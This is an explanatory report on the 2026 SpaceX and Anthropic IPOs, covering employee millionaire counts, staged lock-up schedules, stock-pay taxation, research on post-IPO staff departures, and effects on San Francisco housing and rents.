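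SpaceX is the main reason the total is likely to fall short. The reconstruction of Sacra's estimate assumed that SpaceX had 13,000 employees in January, well below NCEO's figure of 22,000, which may include people who came with xAI. With 22,000 employees and no former staff counted, 47% of employees would have had to be millionaires, instead of 79%. That is still more than twice the proportion Hill.com found, even though Hill.com also counted former staff and used a much higher valuation.

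Sacra could still be right. Hill.com's Anthropic count appears to leave out former employees, and its SpaceX count may miss people whose holdings are hard to estimate. Its summer projection for Anthropic was also too low by about a fifth, and an error of the same size at SpaceX would add almost 900 people.

### How do these listings compare with Google's and Facebook's?

Roughly 1,000 of Google's 2,000 to 3,000 employees were millionaires on paper when it listed in 2004, or between a third and a half of the staff. That proportion is much higher than SpaceX's and much lower than Anthropic's. Inflation makes the recent counts look a little too high by comparison, since $1 million in 2004 bought roughly what $1.7 million buys now.

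Facebook's 2012 listing is harder to compare because People Matters names several executives and investors who gained from it, including Sheryl Sandberg, but gives no count of employees. Facebook as a whole was worth $104 billion when it listed, less than half the value of the options and RSUs that Anthropic's staff held at their company's IPO.

The number of very large fortunes is more unusual than the number of millionaires. Benson told The New York Times that IPOs often make founders billionaires but rarely give hundreds of people more than $100 million each. Fore compared Anthropic's 598 centimillionaires with figures from the wealth migration firm Henley & Partners and found that only New York and San Francisco have more. The comparison overstates the wealth of Anthropic's staff, because much of their stock is unvested and they haven't yet paid tax on it. Even so, SpaceX and Anthropic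 together have produced about 1,000 centimillionaires, roughly as many people as had $1 million after Google's IPO.

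## When can employees sell, and how much will they keep?

SpaceX staff will be able to sell all their vested shares from 9 December 2026, about six months after the listing. Anthropic staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, but must wait until the company reports its 2026 results to sell more. After tax, a highly paid employee in California keeps a little less than half the value of any stock that counts as wages.

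### SpaceX's staged lock-up

Most SpaceX shareholders, including staff, are under a 180-day lock-up that ends in stages. Each stage, set out in SpaceX's prospectus, frees a percentage of a holder's shares. The table applies these stages to an employee with 10,000 vested shares, counting days from 11 June.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Percentage | Shares freed | Total free to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
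| After second-quarter results | about 10 August | 20% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Day 70 | 20 August | 7% | 700 | 2,700 |
| Day 90 | 9 September | 7% | 700 | 3,400 |
| Day 105 | 24 September | 7% | 700 | 4,100 |
| Day 120 | 9 October | 7% | 700 | 4,800 |
| After third-quarter results | about 22 October | 28% | 2,800 | 7,600 |
| Day 135 | 24 October | 7% | 700 | 8,300 |
| Day 180 | 8 December, after trading ends | the rest | 1,700 | 10,000 |

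The employee could have sold another 10% in August if the shares had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the $135 IPO price, on at least five of the ten trading days ending on 6 August. According to Carter, they closed below $135 on all ten, so the employee has to wait until December to sell those 1,000 shares.

Her 10,000 shares were worth $2.1 million at the highest close, on 16 June, but she could not sell any of them. In the two weeks before the first release, they were worth less than $1.35 million.

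She may also have had fewer chances to sell than the table suggests. Companies usually bar staff from trading in the weeks before publishing results, because staff may already know the numbers. If SpaceX does this, she probably couldn't sell the shares released on 24 September and 9 October until after the results came out on 20 October. Staff can get round such a ban by setting up a trading plan in advance, which the lock-up allows as long as no shares are sold before they are released.

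The lock-up also stops holders from pledging their shares for a new loan or buying protection against a fall in the price. They can give shares to relatives or charities, but the recipients must accept the same lock-up. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that ran the IPO, can release anyone early.

Elon Musk can't sell any of his SpaceX shares for 366 days, until June 2027, and none of the early releases apply to him. Several other shareholders agreed to keep some of their stock locked up for longer. They can sell that stock in six stages, starting when SpaceX reports its results for the last quarter of 2026 and ending when it reports those for the second quarter of 2027. These shares and Musk's together make up about 60% of the company.

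### The IPO shares with no lock-up

SpaceX reserved up to 27.8 million IPO shares, worth $3.75 billion at the IPO price, for chosen buyers. These buyers could include employees, business contacts, and executives' friends and family.

An executive's friend who bought 1,000 of these shares for $135,000 could have sold them at the June high for a profit of about $76,000. An employee who had spent ten years earning her shares had to wait until August to sell. The friend risked his own money, and would have a small loss if he still held the shares on 4 December, but unlike most of the staff, he could choose when to sell.

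### Anthropic's terms

On the morning of the listing, Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. They can sell a further 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore. The first-day release did not include the founders.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a commentary by fund manager Michael Kramer, lists the first share releases described in the prospectus, which cover investors as well as staff.

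| Date | Maximum number of shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

After that, more shares become available to sell about every two weeks following each set of results, until none remain locked up. An employee with 10,000 vested shares could therefore sell 1,000 on the first day, 3,500 after the 2026 results, and the other 5,500 in stages over the following months.

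The 315 million shares in the first release all belonged to current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. If that was 10% of their stock, they hold about 3.15 billion shares, and the 35% release will free about 1.1 billion of them. This group would then account for roughly two thirds of the 1.7 billion shares due for release after the results. The four releases before that are probably mostly for outside investors.

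The total of 3.15 billion is more than all the options and RSUs outstanding at the listing, so the 10% was probably a percentage of everything a person held, including unvested stock. But employees could sell only vested stock, so someone who joined in 2026 and had only unvested RSUs could sell nothing.

The seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO itself at $83 a share, for about $280 million each, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That was about 1.4% of each founder's stake. Novaknown objected that they sold before the public could trade, at a price that excitement about the IPO had already raised. Investors who bought at the first trade price of $111.50 had lost 27% by 24 November.

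The founders got a guaranteed price, but an employee who sold at the close that day received 17% more, at $97.17 a share.

### Why do companies release shares in stages?

If a lock-up ends on a single date, investors expect a rush of sales, and the price can fall well before that date. Releasing the shares in stages may reduce that effect, as Quartz explained when SpaceX published its plans.

SpaceX may also have chosen early releases because they could increase demand for its stock as well as supply. Since May 2026, a large new company has been able to join the Nasdaq-100 share index after only 15 trading days. A company has a larger weight in the index when more of its shares are available to trade, so funds that track the index then have to buy more of them.

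One objection is that outside investors pay for the employees' windfall. Index funds buy whatever the price, so people saving for retirement may end up with shares that insiders were keen to sell. Kramer is concerned about the number of shares coming to market. By his count, Anthropic's releases up to 2 February will raise the number available to trade from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion, and he expects the price to drift lower if holders sell.

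Staging the releases doesn't answer this objection, because outsiders must still buy every share that insiders sell. An employee with nearly all her wealth in one company has a good reason to sell even if she thinks the price is fair. The objection would be more serious if insiders were selling because they knew the shares were overpriced. The release dates are also public, so investors who choose their own shares can account for them before buying. The objection is strongest for index funds, which can't do this.

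### Have employees been selling?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much stock ordinary employees have sold. Directors, senior executives and very large shareholders must report their trades, but other employees don't have to. Trading volumes give only an upper limit on how much employees sold.

SpaceX's largest release so far was in October, when about 1.3 billion shares became available to sell. The stock fell about 9% that day and around 197 million shares changed hands, according to Carter. Even if all of those were newly released shares, holders sold only 15% of the release that day. The true percentage was probably much lower, since about 94 million shares traded on a normal day in the weeks before 4 December. The sellers also included investors, who held many of the released shares.

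SpaceX had just reported its first profitable quarter as a public company, with revenue up 161% on a year earlier to $14.6 billion. That makes the fall hard to blame on poor results, though investors may have hoped for better. New supply of shares, or fear of it, is a likely cause. If so, the market had not fully allowed for a release that SpaceX had announced months earlier.

On Anthropic's first day, investors traded 857 million shares. Staff could have sold at most 315 million of them, or 37%. Selling that many at the closing price would have earned them about $31 billion before tax and the cost of exercising options. Kramer pointed out that the volume doesn't show how many they actually sold. Anthropic's accounts will eventually show how many options staff exercised, which will be a rough guide to how many shares they sold.

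Both stocks have since fallen below their IPO prices. SpaceX closed at $132.01 on 4 December. Anthropic closed at $88.30 on its second day of trading and at $81.91 on 24 November, 16% below its first-day close. Technology shares in general fell heavily in the autumn, so employees' sales can't explain the whole decline at either company.

SpaceX will face another test on 8 December, when up to 797.6 million shares become available to sell. They were worth about $105 billion at the 4 December price, which is more than eight days of normal trading.

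### How does the tax work?

The US taxes stock pay first as wages and then as an investment. RSUs are taxed as wages when the shares are delivered. For most options, the gain is taxed as wages when the employee exercises them. If she keeps the shares, she owes tax on any further gain when she sells, at a lower federal rate if she has held them for more than a year.

The table shows the top rates for someone living and working in California.

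| Tax | Stock that counts as wages | Gain on shares held for over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | 37% | 20% |
| Medicare tax, or federal tax on investment income | 2.35% | 3.8% |
| California income tax | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Total | 52.65% | 37.1% |

These rates apply only to the top part of a person's income. California's 13.3% rate, for example, starts at $1 million. The examples below apply the top rates to the whole amount, so they overstate the tax for anyone whose other income doesn't already reach the top brackets. They also leave out California's disability insurance tax, which is a little over 1% of wages.

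Texas has no state income tax, so a SpaceX employee at Starbase would owe 39.35% on stock that counts as wages. California still taxes stock pay that an employee earned while working in the state, so moving to Texas just before selling doesn't remove the whole California tax bill.

### An RSU example

When RSUs vest, the employer usually withholds some of the shares to cover tax, as SpaceX did in the spring of 2026. The employer can also sell some of the shares on the market to pay the tax, and SpaceX's lock-up permits these sales.

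The amount withheld is often too small to cover the tax owed. Employers can withhold federal income tax at a flat 22% on the first $1 million of such pay in a year, even for someone whose top rate is 37%. California's flat rate for stock pay is 10.23%. With Medicare tax, the total withheld is 34.58%, compared with the 52.65% a top earner owes. SpaceX withheld only about a quarter of the shares, so some of its best-paid staff will probably owe more when they file their returns in April 2027.

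Suppose a SpaceX employee in California has 1,000 RSUs that vest on 16 June, the day of the highest close. She keeps the remaining shares until 4 December.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value at vesting, at $211.39 a share | $211,000 |
| Total tax owed | $111,000 |
| Tax paid by withholding 346 shares | $73,000 |
| Tax still to pay | $38,000 |
| Value of her other 654 shares on 4 December | $86,000 |
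| What she has left after paying the tax | $48,000 |

If she could have sold everything on the day the RSUs vested, she would have kept about $100,000, but the lock-up prevented that. The share price fell 38%, but the amount she keeps fell by more than half because her tax bill is based on the June price. If the shares dropped below about $58, she would owe more tax than they were worth.

Selling at $132.01 would give her a capital loss of about $52,000. She could use it to offset gains on other shares, such as SpaceX stock she bought years ago. If she has no such gains, she can deduct only $3,000 of it from her other income each year.

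Anthropic's listing did not create a tax bill of this kind, because none of its outstanding RSUs had vested. Staff will owe the tax as their RSUs vest, based on what the shares are worth then.

### An option example

At $83 a share, the hypothetical employee has a gain of $1.2 million on her 15,000 vested options. If she exercises them all and sells the shares the same day, the gain counts as wages, so she owes $631,800 in tax and keeps $568,200, or 47%. A colleague in Texas with the same options would keep $159,600 more.

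One of the hypothetical Anthropic engineers, who joined in November 2024, had options with a gain of $27.5 million at the IPO price. She would have to wait for her lock-up to end before selling the shares. But if she could sell 10% of her total holding on the first day, she could exercise about 34,000 options and sell the shares at the close for a gain of $3.2 million, leaving her with about $1.5 million in cash after tax.

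Some employees have incentive stock options, which can qualify for a lower tax rate. They owe no ordinary income tax when they exercise these options. If they keep the shares for at least a year after exercising and sell at least two years after the grant, their whole gain counts as an investment gain. At $83, the invented employee would owe $445,200 on her $1.2 million and keep $754,800, which is $186,600 more than if she sold immediately.

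To get the lower rate, she has to risk the price falling while she waits. If it fell more than 24%, to below about $63, she would have done better to sell on the first day and pay the higher rate.

Early employees can benefit most from these options because the law caps the stock that can become exercisable each year at $100,000, based on its value on the day of the grant. Cameron reported an average exercise price of $2.91 at Anthropic. At that price, the cap covers about 34,000 options, with a gain of $2.8 million at the IPO price. At $58.90, it covers only about 1,700 options.

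The danger is the alternative minimum tax, a second way of calculating federal tax that does count the gain on the day of exercise. If the invented employee exercised her 15,000 options when the shares were worth $83 each and kept the stock, this tax could increase her bill by up to about $336,000. If the shares then fell to $20, they would be worth $300,000 in total, less than the tax. She could claim the extra tax back against later bills, but that might take many years. Many technology workers were in this position after the crash of 2000.

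An employee can avoid the alternative minimum tax on incentive stock options by selling the shares in the same calendar year she exercises the options. SpaceX's staff have about three weeks between the end of their lock-up and 31 December to do this. Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their stock in 2026, so anyone there who exercised incentive options on more shares than that this year may owe tax on shares she can't yet sell.

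## Will newly rich employees stay?

Some employees will probably leave over several years, often for start-ups, which is the pattern economists found when they studied earlier listings. Many at SpaceX and Anthropic also have a reason to wait, because they would lose a lot of unvested stock by resigning. It is still too early to tell how Anthropic's listing will affect its staff.

### What holds people, and what lets them go

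An employee who resigns keeps her vested stock and forfeits the rest. The table shows what four hypothetical employees from earlier examples would keep and lose, before tax, if they resigned on the day of a listing at $83 a share.

| Employee | Keeps | Gives up | Value of one month's vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 options at $3, joined three years earlier | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | $33,000 |
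| Anthropic engineer, joined November 2024 | $13.8 million | $13.8 million | $573,000 |
| Anthropic engineer, joined March 2026 | $0 | $3.3 million | $69,000 |
| Anthropic engineer, joined June 2026 | $0 | $1.4 million | $29,000 |

The two engineers who joined in 2026 receive no stock until their first anniversary, so they have a strong reason to stay at least that long. The engineer who joined in 2024 earns $573,000 for every extra month she works, but she may already have all the money she needs.

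Unvested stock gives employees a much stronger reason to stay at Anthropic than at SpaceX. Anthropic's outstanding RSUs, all unvested, were worth about $16 million per employee at the IPO price. SpaceX's were worth about $750,000 per employee, using NCEO's headcount of 22,000. Individual holdings vary widely at both companies.

A lock-up is a weaker reason to stay, because it also applies to former staff and resigning doesn't extend it. But it can make leaving expensive for someone with options. Suppose the 2024 engineer resigned in December and her plan gave her three months to exercise. Exercising her vested options would cost $500,000 and could create a tax bill of about $7.2 million. Selling as much as she could on the first day would have left her with only about $1.5 million after tax. If she stays until Anthropic's next release of staff shares, she should be able to sell enough to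 cover both the exercise cost and the tax.

Each month's vesting leaves an employee with less to lose by leaving, unless the company grants her more stock. New grants become expensive once the share price has risen. The first employee in the table is earning $400,000 of stock in her final year of vesting, from a four-year grant worth $60,000 when she received it. To keep her pay at that level, the company would have to grant her $400,000 of stock for each further year, more than six times the value of her original grant.

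New recruits can't expect gains like hers. Anthropic's IPO price was about 28 times the average exercise price of its staff's options. If the shares rose that much again, the company would be worth more than $40 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. Anyone hoping for a gain that large has to join a younger company or found one.

### Who left after earlier listings?

Companies tend to list at a particular stage of growth, when some staff might leave anyway, so counting departures after an IPO doesn't show that the IPO caused them.

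The economist Shai Bernstein got around this problem in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). He compared companies that went public with companies that filed for an IPO and then withdrew. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, so he also used changes in the Nasdaq while banks were collecting orders for the shares. A fall in the Nasdaq during that period makes a company more likely to withdraw, but it probably has little effect on how inventive the company is years later. If companies that filed before the market rose go on to lose more inventors than companies that filed before it fell, the listing is a likely cause.

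Bernstein analysed patents from nearly 2,000 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Dworin summarised the main results for SSTI, a US non-profit that promotes technology-based growth. Inventors were roughly 18% more likely to leave after an IPO, and more likely to start new ventures. The average quality of newly listed companies' innovations was about 40% lower five years after the IPO. An early draft, Bernstein (2011), put the decline at 50%.

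Departures explain only part of that decline. The quality of patents by inventors who stayed fell by 48%, according to the US think tank Third Way. Bernstein measured quality by how widely others used the invention. Newly listed companies also hired new inventors and bought outside technology, often by acquiring other companies. So they could lose many of their original inventors and still have new products to sell.

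*IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2020) covers all employees, not only inventors. It uses US Census records linking workers to employers, and compares completed and withdrawn IPOs using Nasdaq returns in the 60 days after filing. On average, 2.3% of employees left for key positions at start-ups within three years of the filing, compared with 1.5% at public companies generally. The paper estimates that completing an IPO raised this rate by more than five percentage points. The effect was strongest at high-tech companies and among younger and better-paid staff.

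Five percentage points would be about 265 people at Anthropic and 1,100 at SpaceX. But the effect can't be that large at every company. Most companies that file go public, so if each listing added five points, the average would be higher than 2.3%. This method mainly measures the effect on companies whose listing depended on the state of the market, and they may be unusual. The finding that departures rise is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much they rise.

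Despite these departures, employment at the companies in the study grew by more than 22% a year in the three years after filing. New recruits received larger pay rises on joining than they would have without the IPO, while the pay of existing staff did not change significantly. That fits the idea that a listed company has to offer more to attract people, though these companies may also have had to pay more because they were hiring so many.

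### Do people leave because they are rich?

The same researchers have given two explanations for the departures. In *Going Entrepreneurial?*, a 2017 working paper, they argued that an IPO makes many employees with stock wealthier, and so more able to take the risk of joining a start-up. The researchers also found no change in the rate at which people left for established companies.

By 2020, Babina and colleagues preferred the explanation that a listed company faces pressure for short-term profits and takes fewer risks on new ideas, so its more entrepreneurial employees leave.

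Bernstein suggested the windfall as one possible reason inventors leave. Third Way turned this suggestion into a claim that early innovators often cash out and move to start-ups. That may be true, but patent records can't confirm it, because they can show that an inventor changed employers but not whether she sold any stock.

The explanations imply different timing for departures at the three companies. If wealth is the main cause, some employees should have left after selling shares in tender offers, and more should leave as lock-ups end. If caution is the main cause, employees should start leaving once their company is public and changes how it works, regardless of how much stock they have sold.

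Caution may matter less at first in these cases. Part of the argument is that a listing spreads ownership and weakens the owners' hold on managers, but SpaceX's IPO covered only about 4% of the company and Anthropic's about 5%, so ownership changed little. Both companies now have to publish quarterly results, though, and employees may notice the effect on their work long before ownership changes much.

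### How well does the research fit these companies?

The companies in the research were much smaller than SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Start up and never stop*, a UNC Kenan-Flagler article about the Census research, described a sample of 800 computer and biotech start-ups and their employees from 1992 to 2006. Average pay at the companies Babina and colleagues studied was about $82,000 a year shortly before they filed to go public. A typical windfall there might have paid for a house or a few years without a salary, whereas hundreds of people at Anthropic had at least $100 million of stock at the IPO price.

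Larger fortunes probably make it easier for employees to leave, including to retire. The five-point estimate counts moves to start-ups but not retirements, so it could understate total departures from a company as rich as Anthropic.

Founding a direct competitor with that wealth is harder. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round in March 2026, so even someone with $100 million would need outside investors to build a rival. Rockets are also expensive to develop. A researcher who wants to work on the largest AI models has only a few possible employers, and she may stay with one because she couldn't do the same work at a small company.

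Patents are also an uncertain measure of what an AI company loses when researchers leave. Babina and colleagues pointed out that a company's choice to patent an invention depends on its strategy, which may change when it goes public. A company that kept more of its methods secret would appear less inventive in patent data even if its research had not changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic will offer a comparison a little like Bernstein's. Anthropic listed in November, while OpenAI put off its IPO after SpaceX's shares fell. If Anthropic has a much higher departure rate than OpenAI over the next few years, that would be weak evidence that listings cause people to leave, because the companies also differ in pay, hiring and culture, and OpenAI's staff have already sold far more stock.

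### Had tender offers already let people leave rich?

The argument that the listings will change little is strongest for OpenAI, where more than 600 people had already sold an average of about $11 million of stock each by the end of 2025. Many of them could have retired or founded a company without waiting for an IPO. Most employees at start-ups in the 1990s had no similar chance to sell, so research on that period may overstate the effect of a listing on companies that hold regular tender offers.

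Some people left SpaceX while it was private and did well. Tom Mueller, its first employee, founded the space company Impulse Space before SpaceX listed. He told Fox Business that Elon Musk always said the equity would be worth something, and that staff answered, "Yeah, okay someday".

The sales covered only a small part of what SpaceX's staff owned, though. By Hill.com's count, the 400 richest current and former employees had at least $40 billion of stock at the IPO price, or about $25 billion at the December 2025 price. That December, SpaceX approved purchases of up to $2.56 billion from everyone who could sell. But people can afford to leave without selling everything, since someone with $100 million of stock could live well after selling a tenth of it.

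The listing also removed a penalty for leaving SpaceX. While the company was private, it could buy back former employees' shares or bar them from selling in tender offers. Someone who leaves now can sell through a broker once the lock-up ends. This may matter most to people who had already made enough money to leave but stayed to avoid putting the rest of their shares at risk.

The argument is weakest for Anthropic. Its 2025 buyback was small, and many employees chose not to sell in 2026. The roughly 3,000 people who joined in 2026 were too late for either sale. Most of Anthropic's staff will therefore get their first chance to sell a large amount of stock after the listing, like the employees in the older research.

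### What could rivals and employers offer?

William Castellano, who teaches human resources management at Rutgers University, expected most SpaceX staff to stay. "There's no reason to leave," he told Dunham (2026), in *SpaceX IPO could make thousands of employees rich*, provided that staff expect further chances to earn stock. He suggested three kinds of award to keep them:

- options that pay off only if the share price rises
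- shares tied to long-term business goals
- restricted stock that vests over several years

Castellano said his research clearly showed that such awards help to keep staff. That is believable and consistent with Bernstein's findings, because new grants can keep some people who would otherwise leave, even if more people leave after an IPO than before it. Castellano runs a centre that studies employee ownership, and he spoke on the day SpaceX listed, before most staff could sell.

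His first suggestion has become harder to use at SpaceX because the shares have fallen below their IPO price. An option granted at that price would appeal only to someone who expected the shares to recover. RSUs retain employees more reliably, but they too lose value when the share price falls, and it then costs a rival less to match what an employee would give up by leaving.

Some SpaceX options take six years to vest, which also gives employees a reason to stay. OpenAI now lets new recruits start vesting immediately, which helps it hire but gives them less reason to stay for a full year.

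Unvested stock may not do much to keep the most sought-after AI researchers from leaving, because a rival can pay them for what they forfeit. Castellano said he was hearing almost every week about packages of around $100 million, mostly in stock, and that candidates had refused some of them. His information is second-hand and he gave no names, but $100 million is about seven times what the 2024 Anthropic engineer forfeits. He argued that hiring five exceptional engineers this way can be cheaper and less disruptive than buying a whole company, which is how technology firms used to get rare skills.

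Few workers outside AI will get such offers. Dunham wrote that many welders, machinists and factory workers at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas had accepted below-market pay in return for stock. Once their existing grants vest, SpaceX will have to give them more stock or more cash to keep the bargain attractive. Some may move to an employer with higher wages.

Anthropic was still hiring quickly before the IPO. In August it had more than 500 open positions, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to Fore.

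Anthropic may be able to use its own AI to do some of the work of employees who leave. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as telling investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. Anthropic also warned that relying on the models could make it harder to see what is happening in its own operations. It may therefore become less important for the company to keep programmers and more important to keep people who can check the AI's work.

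### What do the first months show?

Headcounts are weak evidence of how many people have left, because a company that hires quickly can lose many employees and still grow. Anthropic had more than 800 employees by May 2025, and Andrew Benson estimated that about 940 of those working there in November 2026 had joined by the end of 2024. These figures could mean that very few of its early staff had left. But the 800 is only a minimum, and Benson may have used past headcounts without subtracting people who had left.

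The listings are also recent. Most SpaceX staff could not sell the bulk of their vested shares until October, and Anthropic's staff could sell at most 10% on the first day. Bernstein measured the effect on innovation over five years, and Babina and colleagues tracked departures for three years. A low number of resignations in the first weeks would be weak evidence that people will stay.

Anthropic is the best-known start-up founded by people who left one of these companies. Seven former OpenAI employees started it in 2021, two years before the earliest reported sale of OpenAI staff's profit units. They raised money from investors, so they didn't need a windfall to leave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Setting standards takes far less money than training large models, so it is a more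 realistic choice for someone who wants to start an organization with a windfall.

### Leaving over safety

Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Some said personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed.

Anthropic has since lost people over the same issue. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September, two months before the IPO. He would have kept any vested stock but forfeited the rest, so he had a financial reason to stay longer. On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction.

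Higher pay may do little to keep someone who thinks the work is dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people within the company are concerned about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Growth may also push out some of the people who joined Anthropic for its focus on safety. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

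The early employees most likely to feel that Anthropic has changed also tend to have the most vested stock. If many of them resign in 2027, the number of departures won't show whether they left because they disagreed with the company or because they could finally afford to.

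## What will the money do to the Bay Area?

Anthropic's IPO will probably push up house prices in San Francisco and bring California billions of dollars in tax over several years. But prices and rents were rising fast before the company listed in November, so the IPO itself can't have caused most of the increase so far. SpaceX's staff will spend much of their windfall elsewhere.

### Where do the newly rich live?

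OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but many of SpaceX's staff work near Hawthorne, in southern California, and others work at Starbase in Texas or at launch sites in Florida. Most SpaceX employees therefore have little reason to buy a house in Silicon Valley.

SpaceX has almost as many millionaires as Anthropic, but Anthropic employees' outstanding awards were worth more than seven times as much as SpaceX employees' at the IPO price. Most of the new employee wealth is therefore at Anthropic, a San Francisco company, and OpenAI's staff add to that wealth with cash from their tender offers.

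California gains from more of these employees than the Bay Area does. A SpaceX engineer in Hawthorne, for example, pays state income tax on her windfall even if she spends none of the rest in the Bay Area.

### How fast have prices and rents risen?

San Francisco's median home price was almost 15% higher in the three months to May 2026 than a year earlier, the fastest growth in the country, according to figures from the property firm Redfin reported by Quartz. Some homes sold for at least $1 million above the asking price, and one seller reportedly offered to take OpenAI or Anthropic shares as payment. In August, *'A million dollars over asking'* (Delouya, 2026) described the city and its suburbs as fast becoming the country's hottest housing market.

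Rents have risen even faster. The median for a one-bedroom flat had passed $4,000 by early July (Song, 2026, *San Francisco rent prices hit new records, holding above the $4,000 mark*). By early December it was $4,410, up 26% in a year, and a two-bedroom flat cost $6,620 (Wang, 2026, *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市*). National conditions don't explain this, since the median asking rent across the 50 largest US metropolitan areas was only $1 higher in October than a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *US rents rise for first time in more than three years*).

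La Vie Zine's *San Francisco Housing Forecast* (2026) reports that the property website Realtor.com expects San Francisco prices to soar in 2027 while sales fall. Realtor.com benefits from interest in the housing market, but prices could rise even as sales fall. Mortgage rates were above 7% in the autumn, which deters buyers who need a loan and owners who would have to give up a cheaper one. Someone who has just sold $3 million of stock can pay cash. If few homes are for sale, a few hundred such buyers could raise prices.

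The 15% rise came before SpaceX or Anthropic had listed. Tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic may have contributed, and some buyers may have been spending in expectation of an IPO.

Hiring is a more likely cause of the higher rents. An employee who has made $10 million will probably buy a home. But the roughly 3,000 people who joined Anthropic this year also need somewhere to live, and most of them have no vested stock yet. The Diff, a finance and technology newsletter, similarly argued that Facebook has affected Bay Area housing more by employing tens of thousands of people locally than by creating a few thousand millionaires at its IPO. Facebook began to affect housing there in the summer of 2005, when its early team rented a house.

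### Do IPOs raise house prices?

The most direct evidence comes from *Cash to Spend* (Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, 2018), a study of Californian IPOs from 1993 to 2017. It builds price indexes that adjust for differences between the homes sold, such as size, and compares homes near each company's headquarters with others in the same county. The comparison covers the 90 days before and after three events: the public filing, the listing and the end of the lock-up. If prices near the headquarters rose more, the IPO was a possible cause.

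| Distance from headquarters | Filing | Listing | End of lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 mile | 2.2% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Within 5 miles | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Within 10 miles | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Within 10 miles, after subtracting usual extra growth | 1.0% | 0.8% | about 0% |

The last row matters most. Companies may choose neighbourhoods where prices are already rising, so the economists repeated the test with the real locations but false dates. Prices within ten miles still grew about 0.6% more than elsewhere, so the economists subtracted this from their results. Within one or two miles, the extra growth with false dates was about as large as the whole apparent effect, so the high figures in the first row are unreliable.

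House prices moved at the filing and the listing, when staff could not yet sell their shares. Hartman-Glaser and colleagues suggested that this was because Californian banks are used to lending to people whose wealth is in start-up stock. In earlier research on Denver, they had found the largest effect at the end of the lock-up, perhaps because lenders there were more cautious. But their data did not identify the buyers, who may have included people hoping to resell to newly rich staff.

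The published version, *Cash to spend* (Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, 2023), puts the rise at 0.7% to 0.9% around the filing and listing dates. It gives more weight than the earlier version to the end of the lock-up, when it finds that house prices depend on how the shares have performed since the IPO. In a further test that treated San Francisco Bay as a barrier to commuting, house price increases were lasting after filings but only temporary after listings and the end of lock-ups.

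The 2018 estimates add up to a 1.8% rise in home prices for each IPO. That is $27,000 on a $1.5 million home, whereas a 15% rise would be $225,000. Anthropic's effect could be much larger than average, because its IPO was the biggest on record and the study found larger effects where the company raised more money.

The method would also work poorly for a listing this large. A ten-mile circle around an office in central San Francisco covers the whole city, which is its own county, so no homes in the county would be left for comparison. If Anthropic's staff push up home prices across the region, comparing one part of it with another will miss most of the effect.

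If Anthropic's listing follows the usual pattern, much of its effect will appear by February 2027, before most staff can sell more than their first 10%. Any further rise as the lock-up ends will depend on the share price, which had fallen below the IPO price by 24 November.

### How much cash has reached Anthropic's staff?

Tax receipts are the first rough evidence of the effect. California employers withheld about $1 billion in state income tax in November on stock pay connected with Anthropic's IPO, according to *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser.

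California withholds tax on stock pay at a flat rate of 10.23%, so $1 billion in withholding implies about $9.8 billion of stock pay. That is about a third of the $31 billion that staff could have sold on the first day, so many probably sold less than they were allowed to. The estimate excludes people who work outside California and sales of shares that staff already owned, so total sales may have been higher.

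After tax at the top rates, about $4.6 billion of the $9.8 billion would remain. That would buy 2,300 homes at $2 million each without a mortgage. Staff will save or invest much of the money, and some already own homes in the city, but even a fraction of it is a lot for one housing market to absorb in a few months.

### What do tenants lose and owners gain?

An owner whose $1.5 million home gains 15% in value is $225,000 richer on paper. She benefits fully only if she sells and moves somewhere cheaper, because other homes in the city will cost more too.

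A tenant moving into a one-bedroom apartment pays about $910 a month more than she would have a year ago. Under the common rule that rent should take no more than 30% of income, she now needs to earn about $176,000 a year, up from $140,000. Engineers at Anthropic can easily afford that, but most teachers and nurses can't.

Tenants who stay put have more protection, because San Francisco limits annual rent increases in most of its older buildings. But landlords can usually charge a new tenant the market rent, so they have a reason to want long-standing tenants out. If a tenant pays $2,500 a month for a flat that would now rent for $4,410, her landlord could collect almost $23,000 more a year from someone else.

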